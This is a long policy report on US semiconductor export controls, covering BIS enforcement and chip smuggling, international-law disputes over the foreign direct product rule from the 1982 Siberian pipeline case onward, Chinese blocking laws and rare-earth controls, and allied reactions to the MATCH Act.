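Money may not be BIS's only problem. In July 2026 former officials told Politico that BIS had stagnated and was slow to make decisions, which could have let thousands of advanced chips reach China, according to TechNews' *美媒：美監管機構未盡責，數千高階晶片恐流向北京* (2026). The White House replied that the anonymous complaints only showed the official in charge was decisive. Unnamed officials also told The New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the Megaspeed investigators in August 2025, citing permission from the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. The Commerce Department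 says it acted "strictly by the book". The officials' accounts are anonymous and one-sided, so they are weaker evidence than the staffing figures.

An end-use check, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are there, can fail even when BIS has someone to send. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China when inspectors arrived, and had been replaced with nonworking dummies bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check in advance who will meet them and test whether the machines run.

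Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, which would cost about $4 billion at $30,000 per chip. The range is wide because they relied on press reports, sellers' claims and other indirect evidence. The billions of dollars alleged in recent prosecutions make the bottom of the range look too low, though not all of those cases concern 2024.

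Even the median is small compared with the nearly 900,000 chips that the US government approved for China in six months. Those licenses probably reduce demand for smuggled chips of the same class and lead smugglers to concentrate on better ones.

Location verification would let BIS or the seller check where chips are without a visit. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip in Johor can reply to a server in Singapore almost at once, but a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, needs at least 38 milliseconds for the round trip. A smuggler can add delay to make a chip seem farther from the server, but can't make it seem closer. The method can't locate a chip that is in a crate or switched off, though investigators would have a reason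 to look for a chip that stops replying.

Avellar and Grunewald rate location checks as highly effective and not invasive, and think BIS could introduce them within about a year. They rate on-site inspections as equally effective but invasive, video inspections as moderately effective, and checks of shipping documents as poor because companies can forge the documents. They also give a high rating to a simpler idea, demanding at short notice that a buyer send back a few randomly chosen chips. These ratings are the two researchers' judgments. Export enforcers don't yet use location checks or return requests, so nobody knows how well either would work against a determined smuggler. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install, but a smuggler would not install it.

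The other main proposal is for BIS to accredit private auditors, who would inspect data centers and check whether exporters had vetted their customers. No such system exists yet. It could add inspectors much faster than BIS can hire them, and BIS could make an audit a condition of a license, so that exporters would bear the cost. But auditors paid by exporters have a reason to go easy on them, so BIS would have to check some audits itself and withdraw accreditation from auditors that missed obvious fraud.

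## May a state regulate goods made in another country?

No treaty settles whether the United States may regulate a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan, so lawyers argue from custom, the practices that states follow and accept as law. They distinguish between enforcing a law abroad, which requires the other state's consent, and making rules about conduct there, which is easier to justify. The American Law Institute, a body of US judges, professors and practicing lawyers, concluded in 2018 that a state may make such rules if it has a "genuine connection" to what it regulates.

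BIS mostly avoids the limit on enforcing a state's laws inside another country, because its main means of enforcement is control over what American companies supply. The dispute is about whether the use of an American machine in a foreign factory connects the chips made there to the United States strongly enough for it to regulate them.

### The grounds of jurisdiction

In 1982, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, responded with one of the fullest legal cases against a rule of this kind. Their *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) tested the American controls against two generally accepted grounds of jurisdiction, territory and nationality, and two more controversial ones, effects and protection of the state. The same tests apply to US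 controls on a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes for Huawei.

Under the territorial principle, a state regulates people and goods inside its borders. The foundry makes the chip in Taiwan and ships it from there. The only link to American territory is that one of the foundry's machines came from a factory in California, perhaps many years ago. If a Japanese company built the machine in Japan from American blueprints, even that link is missing.

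A state may also regulate its own nationals wherever they are. The Community relied on the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, in which the International Court of Justice held that a company traditionally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. By that test the foundry is Taiwanese, and a Malaysian-incorporated subsidiary of an American toolmaker is Malaysian. (The principle does support the United States in a case like Seagate's, in which BIS alleged that an American company had ordered or caused the shipments.)

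The effects doctrine lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has direct, foreseeable and substantial effects at home. US courts developed it mainly for cartels, where foreign companies agree abroad on prices that Americans then pay. BIS could argue that a chip for a Chinese weapons laboratory harms American security. But that harm depends on what the Chinese government later does with the weapons, so it is much less direct than a price increase. The argument is very weak for a power chip in a Huawei phone charger.

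The protective principle lets a state act against foreign conduct that threatens its security or the working of its government, such as counterfeiting its money. In 1982 the European Community could easily argue that the principle did not cover the pipeline controls, because the Commerce Department had based them on its foreign policy powers and not on national security. That argument does not work against the chip controls, which BIS justifies by military risks. But the Community also described the principle as limited to conduct that developed legal systems generally treat as a crime. That objection still applies, because selling processors is an ordinary business.

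The rule therefore fits none of the traditional grounds for jurisdiction well when the maker and seller are foreign. It is easiest to justify for an advanced chip going to a military user, and hardest for an everyday part that passed through an American inspection machine.

### Can a seller attach conditions that follow the goods?

American officials argue more simply that no foreign company has a right to American technology. Since the United States could refuse to export it at all, they say, it may export it on condition that the recipient doesn't use it to supply certain buyers.

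Some legal scholars support a version of this argument. Jeffrey Meyer's *Second Thoughts on Secondary Sanctions* (2009) argues that a state may forbid companies on its own territory to deal with foreigners who trade with its adversaries, because it is then regulating its own territory. Tom Ruys and Cedric Ryngaert are more critical of American practice, but in *Secondary Sanctions: A Weapon Out of Control?* (2020) they also find it easier to justify refusing access to the American economy than penalizing conduct that has no real link to the United States. If they are right, the tools that foundries fear most are also the easiest to defend legally. BIS can more easily justify ordering Lam Research, an American company, to stop servicing a foundry's machines than fining a German company for selling German-made sensors to China.

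The Community rejected the argument about conditions. "Goods and technology do not have any nationality," it wrote, and it knew of no rule of international law that based jurisdiction over their foreign owners on where they came from. It cited a 1953 Hong Kong judgment and a 1966 Antwerp judgment to support the view that American jurisdiction ends once goods have been unloaded in another country. It also objected to the contract clauses in which European companies had promised to follow US export law. Although a company can promise not to resell a machine, the Community argued that it can't give up its own government's right to object.

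The Community also argued from reciprocity. US law prohibits American companies from joining certain foreign boycotts, mainly to counter the Arab League's boycott of Israel. The United States had thus refused to let other governments use its companies for their foreign policy, and the Community asked for the same treatment. For example, an American court would not have made an Ohio factory obey a French export ban just because the factory used a French patent.

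The strength of the American argument depends on what the foreign company agreed to. It is strongest for the old national security version of the rule, which covers technology that the recipient got only after promising in writing not to pass it on to certain countries. It is weaker for a machine that a foundry bought twenty years ago with no such promise. It is weakest for the South Korean toolmaker whose $5 million etching machine contains a $10 chip from someone else's factory, because that company may never have bought anything from an American supplier. Teter's comparison with contamination is fair in this last case, though it overstates how the rule works in general.

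### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometers to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. European banks were lending the money, and European companies were supplying much of the equipment. The Reagan administration feared that Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas and that the sales would earn the Soviet Union foreign currency.

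When Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan responded by stopping American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. But John Brown in Scotland, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy were using a General Electric design to build turbines for a Soviet gas pipeline, and some of the American parts had already arrived. Alsthom in France also had a license to make the rotor, the most important part of the turbines.

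On June 22, 1982, the Commerce Department extended the controls to Europe in two ways. The first was ownership. Any company that Americans owned or controlled, wherever it was, needed US permission to send such equipment to the Soviet Union, even if it used no American technology. The second was technology. Nobody could send the Soviet Union equipment derived from American technical data, or made in a plant based on such data, if any one of these was true:

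- the US regulations had required a written assurance when the data left the United States
- an American company, or a foreign company under American control, received royalties for the data or had licensed it
- the recipient had agreed by contract to follow US export controls

The technology part was an early and aggressive use of the idea behind today's foreign direct product rule. The royalty test applied no matter when the data had left the United States, so a license that a European company had signed years earlier could now bar it from carrying out an existing contract.

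American businesses objected too. Richard Lesher, the head of the US Chamber of Commerce, complained to the White House about unilateral, extraterritorial and retroactive controls, according to a background paper by the Congressional Research Service (1982). The European Community delivered its legal comments in Washington on August 12.

By then European governments had begun ordering their companies to deliver. Britain used a 1980 act that lets ministers forbid companies to obey foreign trade measures. The UK government's *Statement and Order Concerning the American Export Embargo* (1982) applied the act to the American regulations, and in August the trade secretary gave directions to four companies, including John Brown. The French government requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to make it deliver compressors. The first three compressors left Le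 Havre on August 26.

The United States retaliated the same day by barring Dresser France and its French partner Creusot-Loire from receiving American goods and technology. Dresser France lost access to engineering data on its parent's computer in Pittsburgh. The US Department of Commerce's *Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries* (1982) later extended the bans to companies in Italy, West Germany and Britain. Officials soon limited the bans to oil and gas equipment, and the deliveries continued.

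The District Court in The Hague ruled on this question on September 17, 1982, in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*. Sensor, a Dutch company with a parent in Houston, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the search for oil and gas. The geophones were for the Soviet Union, and Sensor refused to deliver them because of the American embargo. The court found that nationality did not justify applying the embargo to Sensor, because Sensor was Dutch. Protection of the state did not justify it either, because the embargo did not protect the necessary kind of security interest, and nor did effects, because selling geophones to the Soviet Union had no direct effect on American territory. The court ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones or pay 10,000 guilders a day.

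Critics of the foreign direct product rule often cite *Sensor*, but the case is only partly relevant. The United States claimed jurisdiction over Sensor because of its owner, whereas BIS claims jurisdiction over a Taiwanese chip because of the machines used to make it. The court's reasoning about effects therefore applies to chips better than its reasoning about nationality does. The decision also came from a national court of first instance, so no other country has to follow it.

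On November 13 Reagan lifted the controls, saying that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union. The French government denied being party to any such agreement. Siberian gas reached France in January 1984. The Congressional Research Service had doubted that the controls could stop such projects, because it judged that the Soviet Union could build new pipelines without Western technology. The United States never accepted the European legal argument, and no international court ruled on it.

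### Why 2020 went differently

The main difference was the position of each company's own government. In 1982 John Brown could tell Washington that the British government had forbidden it to comply. TSMC had no such order from Taiwan, and a company that defies Washington without its government's support has to bear all the consequences itself.

Timing also mattered. The pipeline controls broke contracts that companies were already carrying out, during a recession, and the Soviet order was hard to replace. In May 2020, by contrast, BIS gave foundries four months to finish Huawei's chips, and TSMC's other customers quickly took over the capacity. TSMC was also more exposed to American retaliation, because a chip factory constantly needs American parts and engineers, while a turbine that already has its American rotor can be shipped whatever the Commerce Department does next.

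Huawei's suppliers also had less reason than Europeans had in 1982 to see the American position as hypocritical. Reagan had ended an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so European leaders could point out that American farmers were still selling to the country that European engineering firms were supposed to stop supplying. In 2020, BIS restricted Huawei's American suppliers at least as tightly as its foreign ones. The position in late 2026 is closer to that of 1982, because the US government is approving large sales of AI chips to China while restricting sales to Malaysia on the grounds that chips sent there might end up in China.

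### Laws that forbid compliance

The British act of 1980 was an early blocking law. Such laws forbid companies from complying with another state's extraterritorial measures or let them recover the resulting losses. The EU and China now have blocking laws, but neither has yet used one against the American chip controls.

| Law | Who must obey it | Foreign measures it has been used against |
| --- | --- | --- |
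| EU blocking statute, 1996 | EU residents and companies | US sanctions on Cuba and Iran |
| China's blocking rules, 2021 | Chinese citizens and organizations, including foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries | US sanctions on five refineries |
| China's Decree 835, 2026 | Any organization or individual | Parts of two EU subsidy investigations |

The EU statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for damages caused by those laws. The annex lists only US measures on Cuba and Iran, so a Dutch toolmaker that refuses a Chinese customer because of the chip controls doesn't break the statute. The European Commission could add those controls, subject to a veto by EU governments or the European Parliament. It has not done so, though European officials still make the 1982 argument, most recently against the MATCH Act.

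Adding them to the statute might not change much. The EU updated it in August 2018 to protect trade with Iran from renewed American sanctions, but the French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project that same month. Most other large European companies also left Iran, since the American market was worth far more to them than the Iranian one. The statute did help some customers of the Austrian bank BAWAG. In 2007 the bank closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans because an American fund was buying it. It reopened them after the Austrian government started proceedings, but only with an exemption from Washington.

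China's 2021 rules are closer to the chip dispute. They cover foreign measures that improperly restrict Chinese companies' normal business with a "third State (or region)", according to China's Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021). An American rule that stops a Chinese company from buying South Korean memory fits that description. A company that runs into such a measure has 30 days to report it. The ministry can then issue an order forbidding compliance, and it can fine Chinese companies that disobey, or exempt them if they ask. Once an order is in force, a Chinese citizen or organization can sue in a Chinese court anyone who causes it losses by obeying the foreign measure, unless the ministry has exempted that party. (The rules do not apply to extraterritorial measures provided for in a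 treaty that China has joined, so China could accept such measures by agreement without changing its law.)

The ministry issued no order for more than five years. Its first, on May 2, 2026, covered American sanctions on five refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the order binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies regardless of their global policies. A Shanghai bank with an American parent can therefore break US law by serving the refineries or Chinese law by refusing them.

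In April 2026 China's State Council, its cabinet, adopted broader regulations, Decree 835. They cover all "improper" extraterritorial measures, including investigations, and have no third-country condition. Officials consider, among other things, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct. In the text published by Xinhua, *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), China also claims extraterritorial jurisdiction for itself over any conduct with an "appropriate nexus" to it. This is similar to the American Law Institute's test, so the two governments now disagree more about which connections count than about the principle.

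Suppose Chinese officials declared BIS's foundry rule improper under Decree 835, and TSMC then refused to ship a 16-nanometer television chip to a designer in Shenzhen. The designer could sue TSMC in China for its losses. TSMC has a factory in Nanjing, so a Chinese court would have something to seize. The authorities could also order TSMC to stop complying with the rule, and if it disobeyed, they could restrict its trade, data transfers and staff travel. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* describes a further sanction, a "Malicious Entity List" of foreigners who promote or take part in measures like the foundry rule. China can freeze or confiscate the assets of those on the list and extend the restrictions to companies they control.

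Lawyers disagree about how much of this threatens ordinary companies. In CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), two lawyers at China's Global Law Office argue that the list is generally for foreign politicians, think tanks and scholars. They add that a company faces administrative penalties only if it disobeys an order addressed to it, and that it can ask for permission to comply with the foreign measure. CMS is more cautious, because the text is broad and nobody knows how officials would handle such requests. CMS's caution seems wiser for a foundry, since the list, as written, covers any foreign organization that takes part.

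So far China has used the decree only to resist EU requests for information, in investigations of the scanner maker Nuctech in May 2026 and the retailer JD.com in August. According to CMS, as of the JD.com case China had not publicly issued an order to a particular company or put anyone on the list. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called BIS's November 2026 rule "long-arm jurisdiction", but that was a protest, not a legal order. China's restraint makes sense because if it forced TSMC or ASML to choose between the two countries, it could lose the chips, machines and service it still receives lawfully.

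Another decree, Decree 834 on supply chain security, could interfere with the rule less visibly by restricting the gathering of supply chain information in China. *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials think even due diligence and audits could lead to penalties. BIS expects foundries to ask who is really behind an order, and a Chinese customer might now have a legal basis for refusing to answer.

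### Have Chinese laws changed what companies do?

There is little sign that these laws have affected the chip trade. No foundry is known to have resumed supplying a Chinese customer because of them, and SMIC supplied Huawei before most of them were in use. China's warning in May 2025 about BIS's guidance on Ascend chips may have made some companies more careful about what they said in public, but that is hard to measure.

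Private lawsuits may matter more. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes two suits by Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, against the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks. Haiyue seeks about $40 million that the banks froze or handed to the US Treasury when Haiyue tried to pay a Hong Kong oil seller. The Chinese chip company Wingtech is also suing its Dutch subsidiary Nexperia for about $1.2 billion, though over Dutch measures rather than the foreign direct product rule. All three cases were pending in mid-2026.

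An earlier case suggests that suits can work when the defendant has something to lose in China. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* (2026) cites a Nanjing Maritime Court report identifying the first civil case under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. A foreign customer had withheld payment from a Chinese offshore-equipment builder because of American sanctions, and it reportedly paid in a settlement. A court would find it much harder to make a foundry in Taiwan produce new chips than to collect a debt for finished work.

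The refinery order may have had more influence on Washington than on companies. After visiting China in May 2026, President Trump indicated he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refineries, according to media reports that Morrison Foerster cites. The timing doesn't show that the order was the reason.

### China's complaint to the World Trade Organization

On December 12, 2022, two months after the first nationwide chip controls, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It argued that the controls broke the general ban on export restrictions and the duty to treat all members equally. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for WTO judges.

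The main trade agreement has an exception for measures that a government "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States reads this to mean that each government decides for itself. WTO panels have rejected that reading since 2019, including in a case about American steel tariffs decided three days before China filed its complaint. But a victory for China would probably have no practical effect. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it.

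The ban on export restrictions plainly covers a government's limits on exports from its own territory. Chips from Taiwan raise a further problem because it is less clear that the ban covers a government's limits on shipments between two other economies. The complaint has not led to a ruling on this or any other question, and BIS has kept expanding the controls.

### China's version of the rule

On October 9, 2025, China's commerce ministry announced export controls on rare earths, using much the same techniques as the American controls. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, including those in the motors of chipmaking machines. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

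| Technique | United States | China, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content of a foreign product | American content above 25% of its value for most destinations, 10% for a few, and zero for some items | Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1% of its value, for listed products |
| Technology used to make it | Listed American technology, software or equipment | Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or making magnets |
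| Affiliates of listed companies | Companies at least half owned by them | Companies at least half owned by them |

The content test copied the de minimis rule but set a far lower threshold. Suppose a Japanese company makes a $5,000 magnet assembly for a chipmaking machine. Under a 25% threshold, the assembly could contain up to $1,250 of controlled foreign material without a license. Under China's 0.1% threshold, $5 of Chinese dysprosium would require a license from Beijing. The technology test copied the foreign direct product rule. It could cover a magnet made in Vietnam with a Chinese process, even if the metal came from Australia. The ownership test came only ten days after BIS's Affiliates Rule.

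China's commerce ministry also said it would review applications case by case if the rare earths were for making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below. TSMC, Samsung and their toolmakers could have needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments for the same production line.

The tests for foreign-made products were due to start on December 1, 2025, but never did. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures until November 10, 2026. On November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). An older licensing system from April 2025, covering seven other rare earths, is still in force.

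No company has therefore had to obey the foreign-product tests, but the tests did help China negotiate with the US government, which suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the same truce. The European governments of 1982 also got results by pressuring Washington after their legal arguments had failed. China's threat was more credible than its blocking laws because foreign manufacturers can't quickly replace Chinese rare earths, just as foundries can't quickly replace American tools.

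## How have allied chipmaking countries responded?

The Netherlands and Japan responded to American pressure in 2023 by adopting their own export controls, and the United States later exempted machines shipped from either country from its newest license requirements. South Korea and Taiwan had no comparable controls on machines by the end of 2024 and got no exemption, though their companies mostly follow the American rules. All four rely on the United States for defense and have companies that earn a lot of money in China.

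| | Part of the supply chain | What Washington wanted | What the government did under its own law | What it refused or avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | Lithography, some deposition | An end to sales of the most advanced lithography machines, then of older ones, then of servicing | Withheld a license for the most advanced machines from 2019; required licenses for many older ones from 2023 | A general ban on servicing machines already in China |
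| Japan | Coating, etching, cleaning, some lithography | Controls to match those of October 2022 | Required licenses for 23 kinds of equipment from July 2023 | Naming China as the target; a general ban on servicing |
| South Korea | Memory, some etching and packaging machines | Limits on machines, parts and advanced memory for China | Left most of the matter to American rules | Cutting off its own companies' factories in China |
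| Taiwan | Foundries and packaging | An end to supplies for Huawei and for Chinese AI chip designers | Limited Taiwanese chip factories in China to older processes; required permits for shipments to Huawei and SMIC from June 2025 | Moving half of its chip production to the United States |

The Dutch restrictions are older than the dispute over the foreign direct product rule. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell SMIC a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light. American officials lobbied against the sale, the license lapsed in 2019, and the government didn't renew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* that ASML has never shipped one of these machines to China.

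### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The American controls of October 2022 put American toolmakers at a disadvantage. Lam Research had to withdraw its engineers from Chinese factories that made advanced chips, while Tokyo Electron could keep selling to them. In January 2023, officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington. They never published it, and the Netherlands and Japan then acted separately.

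Japan's trade ministry added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list on July 23, 2023. Eleven were for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Exporters can use a simpler license for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but not for China. The ministry did not mention China in the measure, and the minister said it wasn't aimed at any particular country.

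The Dutch regulation, which took effect on September 1, 2023, is narrower because Dutch companies make fewer kinds of machine. It requires a license to send certain lithography and deposition machines anywhere outside the European Union, and officials decide case by case.

For ASML, the important measure is overlay, or how precisely a machine aligns each layer of a chip with the one below. The regulation covered immersion machines (the best deep ultraviolet machines) with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometers or less. It did not cover two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. A factory can still print advanced chips on those models by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and causes more defects.

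BIS filled that gap itself in October 2023 by setting the de minimis threshold at zero for machines of this older class going to advanced chip factories in China. It exempted machines that were on the exporting country's own control list. In September 2024 the Dutch government added the machines to its list, and ASML began applying for export licenses to the Dutch government instead of the US government. ASML said it expected no effect on its financial outlook.

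That step was in substance obedience to the United States, but it also took a decision back from Washington. The December 2024 exemptions worked on the same principle.

### The exemption of December 2024

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies they might use the foreign direct product rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron. The officials were unhappy that both companies still sold to and serviced Chinese chipmakers. When BIS published its two new versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment that December, it excused exporters in 33 countries from the license requirements:

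- Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Canada
- the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland
- every member of the European Union except Cyprus and Malta

The exemption was meant for countries with comparable controls of their own. BIS seems to have applied this test generously, since it exempted Iceland, which has no chipmaking equipment industry. Most of the 33 exempt countries are on the list more because the US generally trusts them than because of any particular regulation.

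The exemption depends on where a machine ships from, so a machine that a Dutch company makes in Taiwan and ships from there is not exempt. The exemption also doesn't apply to older versions of the rule, so a Japanese machine for Huawei may still need an American license. Exempted machines remain subject to the EAR, so BIS could require licenses for Dutch machines again by removing the Netherlands from the list of exempt countries.

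The final list of exempt countries unexpectedly left out South Korea. Reuters had reported in July 2024 that a draft would exempt it along with Japan and the Netherlands. An etching machine from South Korea therefore needs an American license to enter a Chinese factory, while a similar machine from Japan going to the same factory needs a Japanese license if it is on Japan's list. The South Korean trade ministry said the effect on its companies would be limited and that it would keep consulting Washington.

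### Did the threat produce the alignment?

The timing suggests that American pressure led the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their 2023 export controls. The Dutch government was willing to sell SMIC an extreme ultraviolet machine in 2018, and neither country restricted older lithography machines until the United States acted. Without that pressure, the 2023 controls would probably have come later and covered less.

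It is harder to say how much the foreign direct product rule contributed. No version of it covered most Dutch and Japanese machines in early 2023, but Huawei's case had shown everyone involved how quickly BIS could write one. American officials also had other means of pressure, including the de minimis rule and control over exports of American parts. The Dutch government extended its control list two months after the reported threat of July 2024, but BIS already required licenses to ship those machines to advanced factories. The Dutch extension is the clearest case of an ally acting after a threat, and it changed little about what China could buy.

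The Dutch and Japanese governments also had their own reasons to restrict exports. The Dutch trade minister gave parliament three in March 2023: keeping Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoiding long-term dependence on other countries, and preserving the Dutch lead in technology. A few weeks earlier, ASML had disclosed that a former employee in China had taken confidential data. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and hosts the American forces that would probably fight in a war over Taiwan. These interests help explain why the controls have lasted, but they had existed for years, so they can't explain why both governments acted in 2023.

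The Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, may have reflected both American pressure and Dutch concerns. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used an emergency law to take control of the company's major decisions. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape BIS's planned rule on affiliates. The minister denied acting under American pressure and said he feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. After the order, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which left carmakers short of chips, and the minister suspended the order in November.

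Taiwan had the strongest reasons of its own to restrict China's access to chip technology, since China claims the island and doesn't rule out taking it by force. Its government limited Taiwanese chip factories in China long before the American controls. But it relied on American law to restrict sales to Huawei and SMIC until June 2025, when it began requiring permits for exports to them. That was almost five years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei and eight months after the discovery of TSMC's silicon in Huawei's AI processors.

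### The MATCH Act

Each ally now decides for itself what to license. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would change that. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved a milder version. Both versions would require the Commerce and State Departments to ask allied governments to adopt controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones. If a government missed the deadline, the United States would have to impose its own controls on machines from that country.

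The table compares the original text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with the committee text in the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026).

| | As introduced | House committee version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
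| License applications | Refused | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | License needed, and refused | License needed, probably with a presumption of denial |
| Immersion lithography machines | All, whatever their overlay | Apparently all, through a reference to BIS's control list |
| Chinese companies | Huawei, SMIC and others, with their affiliates and partners | Advanced chip factories, Chinese toolmakers, and SMIC and two memory makers where US controls already apply |
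| American content that brings a machine under the bill | Anything above zero | Anything above zero |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

If the president signed the bill on December 20, 2026, allies would have until May 19, 2027 under the original text and until August 17, 2027 under the committee's version. An ally could get an extension only if it were already taking concrete steps to align.

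Both texts also cover any foreign machine that contains a chip "presumptively" designed or made with technology, software or equipment under the EAR. This provision matters more than the zero threshold. Under the December 2024 versions of the rule, someone has to establish that the chip came from a factory with American tools, and a presumption would spare BIS that work.

Baumgartner lists several ways to impose the controls. BIS could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly. It could withdraw allied countries' current exemptions, which would undo the bargain of December 2024. It could also restrict how toolmakers use American components, for example by forbidding ASML to put a laser from San Diego into any machine bound for SMIC. This third method does not require BIS to claim jurisdiction over a Dutch product, because the laser is American and still in the United States when ASML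 orders it. It is the easiest to defend legally, but ASML could weaken it by buying more lasers from Japan.

BIS could lift the US controls once an ally had aligned its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its controls, including through how it handled license applications. In effect, US officials would review Dutch licensing decisions for five years.

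South Korea and Taiwan have less to fear from this bill than the Netherlands and Japan. It exempts factories in China that exist when it becomes law, as long as they still belong to companies from outside China and the other countries of concern. That would protect the Chinese plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

### The sponsors' case

The bill's sponsors argue that the current rules hurt American companies without stopping China. American toolmakers can't service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still do, as ChinaTalk reported. If a Japanese etching machine breaks down at one of these factories, its maker can send an engineer to repair it, which gives the factory a good reason to avoid American suppliers when it next buys a machine. One of the bill's stated aims is a "level global playing field", and the committee text forbids any extension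 that would harm American companies' technological lead over their allied competitors.

Senator Pete Ricketts, a leading sponsor, puts more weight on security. He argues that keeping advanced chipmaking machines out of China is necessary to stop it from building its own chip industry, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

The sponsors' best argument is about servicing. A sales ban lets Chinese factories keep using the hundreds of foreign machines they already own, so stopping servicing would probably limit China's production of AI chips over the next few years more than stopping new sales would. But leveling the playing field is a commercial goal, which makes it harder to present the bill to allies as a matter of shared security.

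### The objections from Europe

The Dutch government's main objection is about sovereignty. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Foreign minister Tom Berendsen had made the same point about sovereignty in Beijing the day before, according to the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online.

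At a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position. Germany has a direct stake because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing POLITICO). He added that European controls were effective, with "no leakage".

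Šefčovič's claim is true only by European standards. If Dutch and Japanese law allows ASML and Tokyo Electron to service an advanced Chinese factory, that servicing isn't a leak under those countries' controls, but the bill's sponsors consider it one. The two sides disagree about how much to restrict, so better enforcement of the existing European rules wouldn't resolve the dispute.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limits on sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. That is plausible for ordinary etching and deposition machines, where Chinese companies are close behind and need customers. It is less convincing for lithography, because China has been trying to replace ASML for years and customers there already have strong reasons to want a domestic supplier. Continued sales also have a downside for the United States, since Chinese companies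 can use the machines to make chips in the meantime.

ASML has just reported record sales and could absorb a 10% loss of revenue from the MATCH Act, though the Dutch member of parliament Nicole Maes called the bill "disastrous" for the company. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third in 2025. At its third-quarter pace of €11.7 billion, 20% of a year's sales would be about €9.4 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, which is most of the Chinese business. JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimates a 10% cut in ASML's revenue in 2028.

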